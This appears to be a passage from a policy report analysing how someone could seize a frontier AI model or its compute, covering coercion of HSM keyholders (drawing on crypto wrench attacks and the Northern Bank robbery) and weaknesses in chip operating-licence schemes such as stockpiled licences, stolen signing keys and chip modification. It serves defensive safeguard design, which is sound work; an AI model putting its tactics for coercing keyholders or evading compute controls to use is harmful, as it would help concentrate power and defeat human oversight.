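Coercing a keyholder takes four steps. The usurper has to find out who holds a card, then gain control of that person or someone they love. Next, the usurper has to make the keyholder use the card or hand it over with its PIN. Finally, the usurper has to keep anyone from raising the alarm until it is too late to matter. A safeguard that reliably blocks any of these steps defeats the attempt.

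Coercion works better for stealing a model than for running it on the developer's servers, because theft requires preventing an alarm for less time. A usurper who wants to copy the model must prevent an alarm only until the files have left the servers. If they want to keep running it there, they must prevent one for as long as they depend on the servers, since a developer who learns of the threat can switch the machines off.

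### Attacks on cryptocurrency owners

The best evidence on how often coercion succeeds comes from cryptocurrency. An owner's signing key controls the money, and nobody can normally reverse a transfer signed with it. Attacks on owners are called wrench attacks, after a cartoon about using a five-dollar wrench instead of a cyberattack to get a password.

Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) published the first comprehensive study, *Investigating Wrench Attacks*. They interviewed ten victims and experts, searched 37 online forums and collected 146 news articles, nearly all from a list kept by the security specialist Jameson Lopp. In the articles, they found 105 attacks between December 2014 and October 2023 that met their definition. The attackers got the money or the means to access it in 70 cases and failed in 29, a success rate of 71% where the outcome is known. Attacks typically failed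 because the wallet was empty or because the victim gave false details or refused. Experience with security did not seem to protect owners.

Groups outnumbered lone attackers 100 to 15 in a tally that counts some cases more than once. In five cases, the attackers were corrupt police officers, who took victims to a police station and extorted them with false accusations. A usurper who controls a police force could do the same to a keyholder.

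These cases are a skewed sample. Victims had told the police about only two of the 11 attacks described in the interviews, and newspapers rarely cover unreported attacks. The true success rate is above 71% if victims who pay are the most likely to stay silent, but lower if journalists ignore failed attempts.

More recent counts have the same problem. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* by CertiK, a blockchain security company, lists 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. CertiK (2026) counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same months of 2025, and 33 of the 52 were in France. CertiK includes only public cases that it can verify, and it says verification is easier in Europe, where courts and the press often provide more detail.

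Official French figures are higher, but they don't give a reliable trend. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, reported 77 cases for the first half of 2026. The Russian magazine Хакер, in *Семейной паре два часа угрожали оружием с целью украсть криптовалюту* (2026), compares this with 45 in all of 2025, but CertiK gives 45 for the first half of 2025 alone. According to Lider's *Kripto napadi u Francuskoj* (2026), the ministry says it has no figure for 2025 because it only began recording these cases separately on 1 January 2026. By mid-August, the ministry had recorded 90.

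Attackers seem to be succeeding less often. Хакер reports figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis showing that 12 of 46 documented attempts worldwide (26%) ended in payment in the first half of 2026, down from 49% in 2025 and 67% in 2024. Less skilled gangs, faster police work or fuller reporting of failures could each explain the fall. Attackers still took about $30 million in those six months, according to *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026).

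With a quorum of three, the usurper must force three keyholders to cooperate. If the attempts were independent, all three would work about 35% of the time at the older success rate of 71%, and less than 2% of the time at 26%. The attempts would not be independent, because one alarm could ruin all three and a team that can control one keyholder can probably control others. The data mostly describe criminals attacking private individuals. An armed group would probably do better than these criminals, and an AI developer could protect its keyholders better than most people protect themselves.

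### The Northern Bank robbery

A robbery in Northern Ireland shows that a gang can coerce two officials at once. On 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan, who both worked for Northern Bank in Belfast. 4NI's *Northern Bank trial collapses* reports that the gang told them to go to work as normal the next day or their families would die. McMullan had to get the gang into the bank's main cash vault that night. Pogatchnik's *A perfect crime*, written for the Associated Press, reports that the threat covered both families if either man refused or raised the alarm.

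The gang took £26.5 million. The Irish Times' *Court hears of family's hostage ordeal* reports that lawyers at Belfast Crown Court read out statements to the police in which Ward's mother and brother described how the gang had held the family for 24 hours. Crime+Investigation's *Northern Bank Robbery*, a television channel's account, says the gang held McMullan's wife, Karen, blindfolded at another location for more than 24 hours. Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank-hostage couple deserve thanks, says judge* reports that the trial judge said the couple deserved thanks and that the robbers had used the tactics of terrorism against innocent people.

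The gang did not need to guard either official at his desk because the threat to their families kept them quiet. Anyone checking identities at the door would have seen two authorised employees arriving for an ordinary shift. Someone checking identities at an AI developer would likewise see nothing unusual if coerced cardholders arrived to approve a release.

It is unclear whether the bank required two officials to open the vault or the gang just wanted a second helper. The robbery is therefore good evidence that threats can keep two people silent for a day, but weaker evidence about how well a formal two-person rule withstands such threats.

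Prosecutors later accused Ward of being behind the robbery, relying partly on an alleged last-minute change to the staff rota. The judge acquitted him after they offered no further evidence. The failed prosecution shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether someone acted under threat. This could help a usurper recruit, because a keyholder who joins a plot freely can hope to pass as a victim if it fails.

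### How many captors a quorum requires

Captors count as willing participants. If the usurper must hold m keyholders at once, and each requires c captors, then

willing participants needed = m × c

Three keyholders with four captors each require twelve willing participants.

Four captors per keyholder is an assumption, but real cases are in the same range. Хакер reports that two armed men held a couple in the French town of Alès for more than two hours, fleeing after a neighbour called the police. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reports that five men held a couple and their three children near Le Mans for 40 minutes in January 2026 to get a single access code. Police later detained seven suspects. In the Northern Bank robbery, according to Crime+Investigation, at least five men went to the homes of two officials, which is at least two and a half per official,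 not counting anyone who helped only with the money. Long captivity takes more people, because keeping two guards on duty in eight-hour shifts requires six captors per keyholder.

A usurper may find it easier to recruit twelve captors than three keyholders, even though twelve captors look worse under the counting rule. The three keyholders have to come from a group of five, whereas captors can come from anywhere. If one person in ten would agree, an attempt to recruit three of the five keyholders would almost always fail. The usurper could expect to find twelve captors by asking 120 people, though the 108 who refused could report the attempt.

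Captors also need less skill than a recruited keyholder, and organisers don't have to trust them as much. CertiK describes gangs in which organisers choose the target and local coordinators hire young men for a fixed fee, often through messaging apps. The hired men don't have to know what the code opens, but they count as willing participants because they know they are helping with a kidnapping. CertiK adds that organisers force some of them to take part by threatening them or their relatives. Men coerced this way don't count as willing participants, although the people who threaten them do.

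A larger group is more likely to give itself away. If each participant independently had a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure would be 46% with twelve captors and 14% with three recruited keyholders.

The usurper can use fewer captors if the keyholders don't have to act together. If the HSM stores one approval while it waits for the next, four captors could coerce the three keyholders in turn, as long as threats keep the first two quiet after their release. Requiring all three cards within a few minutes prevents this. But if the keyholders have to meet in one room to present them, a single team can hold everyone there, and fewer than twelve captors may be enough. The usurper needs all m × c captors only if the developer requires the keyholders to act at the same time from different places.

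The usurper may also need to capture only one person if that person works for the issuing authority. In 2024, for example, kidnappers took the head of information technology at Libya's central bank.

An armed group may already have the twelve captors it needs, but a chief executive would have to recruit all twelve and would probably find it easier to ask the administrator for new cards. A head of government already employs police and prison guards, so the number he or she would have to recruit could be anywhere from zero to twelve, depending on how many of the police and guards know what the detentions are for.

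### Court orders and prison

A government can also use the courts to compel a keyholder. An order to a company works through the issuing authority, but an order to an individual puts pressure on one person, who can refuse and accept the punishment.

Some countries have laws that can compel a keyholder to cooperate. In the United Kingdom, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets authorities demand that someone decrypt information or hand over a key. Refusal can bring up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Some notices also require the recipient to keep them secret, which delays any warning to others. But the act exempts keys used only for electronic signatures, so it could apply to a key that decrypts a model but not to one that only signs approvals for the model's release.

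American courts have relied on more general powers. *United States v. Apple Macpro Computer Apple Ma* (2020), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes the consequences for someone who refused. In August 2015 a magistrate ordered Francis Rawls, a suspect in a child pornography investigation, to decrypt several devices, including two hard drives. Rawls unlocked a phone but said he had forgotten the passwords for the drives. A district judge found that he remembered them and, on 30 September 2015, ordered him jailed for contempt of court until he complied.

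More than four years later, Rawls was still in custody. He had not decrypted the drives, and prosecutors had not charged him with a crime. The appeals court then ruled that federal law limits this kind of confinement to 18 months and ordered his release.

The courts had earlier rejected Rawls's argument that decrypting the drives would violate his right not to incriminate himself, because the government already knew what was on them. A keyholder at an AI company would rarely have even that argument, since using a card to approve a release normally reveals no crime. But Rawls had to give access to information that already existed, so the decision does not settle whether a court could make someone sign a new approval.

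Rawls also had more reason to hold out than most keyholders would. One of the judges, Theodore McKee, noted that a conviction could bring at least 15 years in prison, so a few years for contempt may have looked better. An employee with nothing to hide has much less to gain by staying in jail.

This method would serve a usurper poorly because it is slow and public. Rawls had a lawyer, hearings and appeals, and anyone following the case knew what the government wanted. A head of government who used the same process to seize control of a model would need a prosecutor to seek the order and a judge to grant it, though neither would have to know its real purpose. The other keyholders would have months to object or revoke the card, unless the government could keep the proceedings secret.

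### Safeguards against coercion

Keeping the keyholders' names secret is meant to stop the usurper from identifying them, but other people always know the names. The administrator who issues the cards has a list, and colleagues may notice who attends the meetings. CertiK cites a French tax employee who allegedly sold confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals, and customer-support insiders who recorded client data at the exchange Kraken. An outside gang could look for a similar insider at an AI developer. That insider would count as one more willing participant if they knew what the names were for. A chief executive who chose the keyholders already knows their names and doesn't need an insider. Secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the keyholders are independent of the chief executive, which is one reason to publish their names, as ICANN does for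 the root key's representatives.

Distance makes the second step harder. If the keyholders live in different countries, the usurper has to control people in several places at once and avoid several police forces. But an organiser can hire local gangs without travelling. French police arrested four people in September 2026 over kidnappings of cryptocurrency owners, and they suspect that three of them ran the network from prison through social media, according to Loupia (2026), in *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies*. Nuñez has also said that some organisers operate from abroad and hire petty criminals for the attacks. Distance protects keyholders better against a government, whose police normally have no power to arrest people in another country, although the government can still threaten relatives who live at home.

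A duress code, a second PIN that a keyholder can enter under threat, targets the third and fourth steps. Depending on the design, the HSM then locks the key, sends a silent alarm or appears to work normally while doing nothing. If any one duress code blocks the release, and each coerced keyholder has a one in five chance of using theirs, the usurper would get past three keyholders about half the time and past five about a third of the time.

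The strongest objection to duress codes is that keyholders may be too afraid for their families to use them. Attackers who steal cryptocurrency by force increasingly target people close to the owner. Chainalysis found that relatives or acquaintances were the targets in 25% to 30% of attacks worldwide by early 2026 and in over 40% in France, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Captors who know about duress codes can keep the hostages until they have what they came for. A false success message will not fool them for long, because they can check whether the model's files have arrived and the model runs.

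A silent alarm avoids this problem only if it reaches someone willing and able to help. If it goes to the developer's security team, it may alert the chief executive who arranged the threat. If it goes to the police, it offers little protection against a head of government who controls them. An alarm sent to several outside organisations would be harder to suppress, but those organisations would need the power to stop the release.

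A time delay lengthens the fourth step. The developer could require a waiting period of, say, 24 hours between approval and release, and notify all five keyholders when it begins. Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which a similar delay at a cryptocurrency exchange let victims stop a transfer they had made under threat. Cancelling a release during the delay prevents the model from leaving.

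A delay can also increase the number of keyholders a usurper must hold captive. If any one of the five can cancel the release, a usurper who coerces three of them still has to stop the other two from objecting. Holding all five with four captors each takes twenty willing participants, instead of twelve for three keyholders. Under this rule, though, one stubborn keyholder could block a release that everyone else supports, so the developer might prefer to require two objections. The usurper would then have to hold or win over only four of the five.

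But captors can also wait. CertiK describes kidnappers in Malaysia who held a South Korean man for four days in April 2026, until his family reportedly paid 3 million USDT (about $3 million in cryptocurrency). The authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million USDT. An alarm raised after the payment was still useful because most of the money could be recovered, whereas a copied model could not be. A delay of several days would at least force the usurper to find guards for more shifts and explain why several employees were missing.

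A developer would also want a way to shorten the delay in an emergency, for example to release an urgent security fix. If the chief executive can do this alone, a usurper can avoid the delay by coercing the chief executive as well as three keyholders. If the usurper is the chief executive, the delay offers no protection.

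## How a licence on an AI chip works

A usurper who has copied the developer's model still needs chips to run it on, and operating licences for those chips would be a second barrier. An operating licence is a signed message that allows one chip to do a set amount of computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. An export licence, by contrast, is a government's permission to ship a chip abroad and has no effect on whether the chip runs.

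Researchers also call the scheme offline licensing, because the chip checks the signature itself and needs no connection to the issuer. The owner can receive the licence by email and carry it into a sealed data centre on a storage device. The issuer stops a chip by not sending another licence. A remote "off" command would be much easier to defeat, because the owner, who controls what reaches the chip, could block it.

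### A licence delivered by firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version, which builds on earlier proposals by Onni Aarne and colleagues and by a team at the research organisation RAND. The licence check would be part of the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions, so a manufacturer could add it to chips it has already sold. Petrie guessed that a first working version would take three months and a sturdier one six months, though he did not have the chips' unpublished designs.

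When the chip starts, it first checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. This step, called secure boot, stops an owner from loading firmware that leaves out the licence check. But the manufacturer also signed older versions before licensing existed. The chip therefore keeps a counter of the lowest version it will accept, and the counter can only go up. Once an owner has installed the licensing firmware and raised the counter, the old versions no longer work.

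The chip then looks in its memory for a licence, a small file containing a device ID, a licence ID and the number of clock cycles it allows. The device ID must match the chip's own, so an owner can't use one licence on more than one chip. The licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the chip can't reuse an old licence. The number of clock cycles must be sensible. Finally, the chip checks the regulator's signature against a public key that the manufacturer put in the firmware.

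If everything matches, the chip records the licence ID, adds the allowance to a usage meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each tick of the chip's clock. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and stays halted until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. If the chip runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts

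10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

The 6.8 days are running time, and the licence file has no expiry date. A licence stored for a year is still good for 6.8 days, so an owner could stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that before regulators grant new licences, they ask for attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its own identity and configuration, to show that the owner has used the old ones. However, an owner can't save the rest of a licence that is already in use, so someone who switches the chip off after one day loses the other 5.8 days.

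The chip has to store its record of past licences where the owner can't rewrite it. Petrie proposes tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and thinks a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 64 and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to last about 29 days to keep the chip running for five years. The limited number of fuses therefore encourages the regulator to issue longer licences, and anyone who seizes running chips can then use them for longer before needing a new licence.

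Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, seems to have the main features this design needs. Petrie infers this from a product document that mentions secure boot and protection against loading older firmware, but the document doesn't show how much protected memory is free. He accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might get past the check, but expects that doing so reliably for thousands of chips would be much harder.

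### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes removing this single point of failure by building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip. Each block makes its own licence check and controls a minor but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. Disabling a few of the checks would still leave a chip that could not compute correctly.

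Each block generates a random number and sends it to the issuer, usually through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so anyone who unplugs and moves a chip needs new licences to run it again.

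The random number prevents old licences from being reused, as the list of used licence IDs did in the firmware design. An old licence would work again only if the block generated the same number twice. The number is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 1 in 10^25. Stockpiling licences is also much harder, because the issuer can't sign one for a number the block hasn't generated yet.

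A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signature. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The engineering is a greater burden, because designers would have to fit the blocks around everything else on the chip, and a fault in them could stop a customer's work. Owners of data centres with no internet connection may also object to sending out random-looking data that they can't inspect.

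The issuer would have to sign too many licences to activate its signing key separately for each one. Suppose the developer in the running example has 100,000 chips. With Petrie's example licence, the firmware design would need about 14,700 licences a day, or ten a minute. With 10,000 blocks on each chip and daily renewal, the embedded design would need a billion a day, or more than 11,000 a second. Even if keyholders approved a list of chips in advance, the issuer would have to keep the signing key active, as DigiNotar did with some of its keys.

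Petrie would also include some blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, in case a quantum computer or a mathematical advance breaks the first kind. In one variant, each block shares a secret with the issuer. The issuer would have a database of secrets that a thief could copy all at once, as intruders probably did with RSA's seeds. Mixing the types can still make theft harder, because a thief would have to get past every type of block to get a fully working chip, but one break-in could be enough if the issuer keeps all the secrets in the same place.

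### Rules that expire

Both of these designs switch the whole chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research agency ARIA, describes a more selective system. It would place a second, smaller computer, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. Since all data and instructions would pass through this processor, it could, for example, require a licence only for training runs above a certain size.

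A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors. If its sensors detected someone trying to open it, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements about itself. It could also destroy the AI chip by burning out many microscopic fuses. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor would enforce a ruleset that the manufacturer installs at the factory and authorised parties can later update. To make owners install the updates, the processor could block the chip if it went, say, three months without one. A ruleset could also have an expiry date, after which the chip would either stop working or fall back on a simpler baseline ruleset.

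The baseline protects chip owners. It might always allow small groups of chips to run, or allow a particular model with particular safeguards. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it limits what the issuer can take away. They also warn that permanent approval is risky because people may not discover a model's full dangers until long after its release. A usurper whose plan needed only a permanently approved model could run it without a licence, so the licensing requirement would not increase the number of people whose cooperation the usurper needed.

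A ruleset normally applies to everyone, so it is poorly suited to targeting one rival, whereas the issuer of licences can renew one company's licence and let another's lapse. A usurper who gained control of the licensing system could therefore run their own chips and stop other people's.

No version of the guarantee processor could assess what a person does with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching for weaknesses in a computer system, which involves the same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A chief executive with licences for the company's ordinary work might therefore be able to use the same chips for something else, unless the ruleset can distinguish the two uses by their computation alone.

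*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding this hardware to the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate for displacing older chips assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has recently. If growth slows, older chips without the hardware will matter for longer.

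### Two keys worth seizing

A usurper who wants to run licensed chips without the issuer's consent could try to get the licence signing key and use it to issue licences that the chips accept as genuine. They could also try to get the manufacturer's key for signing firmware and use it to authorise a version without the licence check.

In the 2024 design, the firmware key is the more valuable of the two. A licence works on one chip and expires, whereas one forged firmware version could permanently remove the licence check from every chip of the same model, if the usurper can install it. The usurper could also keep the check but replace the regulator's public key with their own. Petrie points out that an employee of the manufacturer could make such changes possible without anyone stealing the key, by creating the altered version or hiding a weakness in a genuine one. This would take one willing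 participant, while theft might take none.

Requiring several people to approve each use of the licence key therefore adds little security if one manager at the manufacturer can get firmware signed. The hacking group LAPSUS$ has stolen signing keys from Nvidia, though not the ones for firmware.

The embedded off-switch prevents this by building the issuer's public key into the circuits, where no firmware update can change it. But this also means nobody can revoke the key on existing chips. Microsoft could shut out Storm-0558 because it ran the mail servers that accepted the stolen key. A licence issuer would not control chips that a usurper held, so those chips would accept forged licences for as long as they worked. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock only one batch.

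Losing the key would be as serious as leaking it. If every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is one more thing to steal, as with any hardware security module (HSM).

The embedded design has a clearer advantage against someone who briefly gains access to the licence key without copying it. Under the firmware design, an intruder with one evening's access to the issuer's HSM could sign 54 licences for each chip, enough for a year. A single licence with an enormous allowance might also be enough, since Petrie requires only that the number be "reasonable". Cutting off the intruder's access the next morning would be too late. Under the embedded design, the intruder would have to come back for each renewal, if the blocks also cap the total allowance they can hold.

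With a guarantee processor, the distinction between the two keys can disappear. Petrie and Aarne propose that it accept updates only from parties named in advance, but an update could change who has to approve the next one. A usurper who got one update through could remove all the other approvers.

None of the designs settles who should hold the licence key. The 2024 paper says only that the regulator should probably not be a chip manufacturer, which might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. The 2025 off-switch paper treats the authorisation decision as out of scope, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as candidates. Petrie and colleagues consider everyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, and acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can easily exert great power over how people use the chips.

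This omission is reasonable in papers about circuits, but it matters a great deal for the count. The off-switch paper describes defences against a secret billion-dollar project and, more ambitiously, a state with physical access to the chips. Even ten thousand security blocks would not slow down an official who runs the licensing body, because the licences would be genuine.

### What exists in December 2026

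No manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that need an operating licence of this kind. The nearest thing in use is Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia introduced in December 2025 to check where its chips are. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described it as optional for customers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors and verifies their identity and location. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), the purpose is to let export officials audit the chips.

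The location check uses the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* explains. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The check can help show that a chip has left a region, but it would do little to stop the usurpers considered here. A chief executive or an armed group that took over a data centre could leave the chips where they were and still pass every location check.

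In August 2025 Nvidia argued against going further and building a remote off-switch, or "kill switch", into its chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Petrie's designs need not be secret, but part of the objection still applies. Without a licensing system, a chip runs for whoever controls it. Adding one creates a key that someone can seize and use to stop other people's chips.

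The US Congress is considering a bill on chip location, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and won a 42–0 committee vote in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a reliable way to show whether they have been illegally diverted. An earlier draft from the same committee lists inspections, company certifications and signal-based location checks among the options. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. The act would not give anyone the power to disable a chip.

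Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's had stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators from both chambers then worked on a compromise. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last committee chairman whose agreement was needed had approved adding the act on 3 December. The negotiators had yet to release the compromise text, which both chambers must pass before it goes to the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act's chances look good.

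A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and that the bill was still in committee in late November. People at the company would have to carry out the order, whereas chips with an operating licence would stop even if everyone there disobeyed.

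The proposal closest to Petrie's designs comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a physicist who used to design chips. In 2025 he was planning a bill to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced processors, the news site Infobae reported. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Foster's party will control both chambers of Congress from January, following the midterm elections described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Infobae's article does not identify who would issue the licences.

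## Seizing licensed chips without the signing key

A licensed chip keeps running after someone seizes it, until its licence's allowance runs out. The chip checks only that the licence is genuine and has some allowance left, and neither changes when armed men take over the building or a chief executive defies the regulator. Whoever controls a data centre can therefore use its chips until then without a signing key, even if the issuer refuses further licences.

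How long seized chips keep working without the signing key depends on how much remains of their current licences, how many unused licences the owner has saved, and whether the usurper can defeat the licence check before both run out. While the chips keep working, licensing does not increase the number of people whose cooperation the usurper needs.

### What a week of computing is worth

Suppose the developer in the running example has 100,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. In a week they would do

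100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations. A usurper who took the data centre just after a weekly licence renewal could therefore, in principle, repeat that training run before the chips stopped. One who arrived at a random moment would on average find half the allowance left. If licences lasted three months, the full allowance would be about thirteen times as large, or 3 × 10^26 operations.

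Some real data centres are much bigger than this example. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about five a week. He expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. As data centres grow, the issuer would have to keep shortening licences to hold constant the amount of computing a usurper could seize.

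Training a model from scratch would be an odd use of a seized data centre, though. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and engineers have to prepare a large run and deal with its failures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 54 times a day. Even if every interruption cut one chip's power and so made it lose the rest of its licence, more than 99% of the chips would still be working after a week. Failures alone would not end the occupation, but the usurper would need engineers, willing or under threat, to keep restarting the run.

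### Running a model takes far less

A usurper who has already copied a finished model only has to run it. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to process each fragment of text. That takes about two operations per parameter, or about 7.4 × 10^10 per fragment. Running 10,000 copies at once, each writing 50 fragments (nearly 40 words) a second, would take about 3.7 × 10^16 operations a second.

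Chips usually run at a smaller share of their top speed when generating text than when training a model. Even at 4% of top speed, about 925 chips would be enough, which is less than 1% of the data centre. Reading long documents would require more chips, and a larger model might need ten times as many, but most of the data centre would still be idle.

A weekly licence may therefore last longer than the seizure of power. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 failed within three days, and successful coups are often over as quickly. If a small group needs the model only to take power, a licence with six days left is as useful as a permanent one. Licensing is a bigger obstacle if the group needs the model for months afterwards, for instance to replace officials who have refused to serve. The group would then have to get renewals, defeat the licence check or find unlicensed chips.

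### Making the licences last

Running a model takes so few chips that the usurper can use them in turns. Petrie's firmware licences have no expiry date, so if the owner has saved a licence for each chip, the usurper can run 1,000 chips until their 6.8 days are up, then switch to the next 1,000. The 100 groups would last 680 days.

With Petrie's embedded off-switch, a chip that is on but idle should use little of its allowance. If each chip had enough for one day of full use, the 100 groups, used one after another, would last about 100 days. This wouldn't increase the total amount of computing, but the usurper could spread it over a period long enough to consolidate power.

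A calendar expiry date would prevent this if the chip had a clock the usurper could not set back. Petrie and Aarne require their guarantee processor to keep accurate time, partly for this kind of rule.

Under the embedded design, cutting the electricity would also disable seized chips, because a chip's allowance is zero when the power returns. Police could do this without entering the building, by disconnecting the site and waiting for its generators to run out of fuel. Under the firmware design, a power cut would destroy only the licences in use, and the saved ones would still work. This defence is not much use against a head of government who controls the police and the power grid.

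Petrie suggests that a chip should ideally store several licences so that its work isn't interrupted, and that the issuer could choose a number that spares owners trouble but still lets it halt the chips in an emergency. These aims conflict, because ten spare licences per chip would keep the whole data centre running for 68 days after the issuer refused to send more. For the embedded design, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or bring in new licences by satellite or on a storage device, but this would give a usurper the same extra days.

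An armed group can use only the licences it finds, but a chief executive could spend months building up a larger reserve in the name of reliability, and the officials who granted it would not know its real purpose. Requiring attestation before each renewal would limit this, but Petrie rates that feature as only of medium importance. He also describes a version of the firmware, intended for chips without secure memory, in which each chip sends a new random request when it starts and waits for the answer. This would also make licences much harder to stockpile.

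Some proposals would leave the usurper with useful computing power even after every licence had expired. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 100,000 chips together would then equal 1,000 at full speed, about as many as the 10,000 copies need, although each copy would probably respond more slowly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities permanently approved the most popular models, most chips that run models might not need an operating licence.

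### One chip and thousands

A usurper who has run out of licences has to defeat the chips' licence check. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing data might require breaking into only one device, while getting around licensing might mean modifying thousands or millions of chips. Whether a physical attack can work on that scale depends on how long each chip takes to modify, how often the attempt fails, and how much equipment is available.

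Suppose 20 teams each need a day per chip and ruin half the chips they work on. They would have 1,000 working chips after 100 days, but would need almost 14 years to process all 100,000. With three specialists per team, the usurper would need 60 willing participants, whereas the developer's quorum requires only three cardholders.

A flaw in the licensing software would be much more useful, because the usurper could use the same exploit on every chip of that type. One willing specialist might be enough to develop it, and a sufficiently capable AI model might make even that person unnecessary. Petrie therefore prioritises preventing attacks that someone could easily repeat on thousands of chips.

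The embedded off-switch is meant to make physical attacks harder to repeat. An attacker usually needs to get past a computer system's defences only once. Petrie argues that with his thousands of security blocks, the attacker would have to succeed every time. He aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That threshold makes sense for secret training runs, but the usurper in the example could run a stolen model on 1,000 chips.

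*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same distinction. Breaking rules on AI development would require many compromised chips, but a few would be enough to break rules on using a model or fine-tuning it (training a finished model further). Breaking those rules on a larger scale would take more chips.

Ansari expects companies trying to avoid licence fees to look mostly for flaws in the software, and thinks well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically. A state with a specialised laboratory could, he thinks, alter almost any chip, but altering thousands would be too expensive. He is more worried that a state might plant a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it. He also doubts that Petrie's blocks have room for the protections they would need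 against physical attack.

The number of people needed also depends on whether the attack is secret. Petrie and Aarne expect a company cheating in secret to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens took part when Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. They think a state might use hundreds of people in secret, or thousands of experts if it broke the rules openly.

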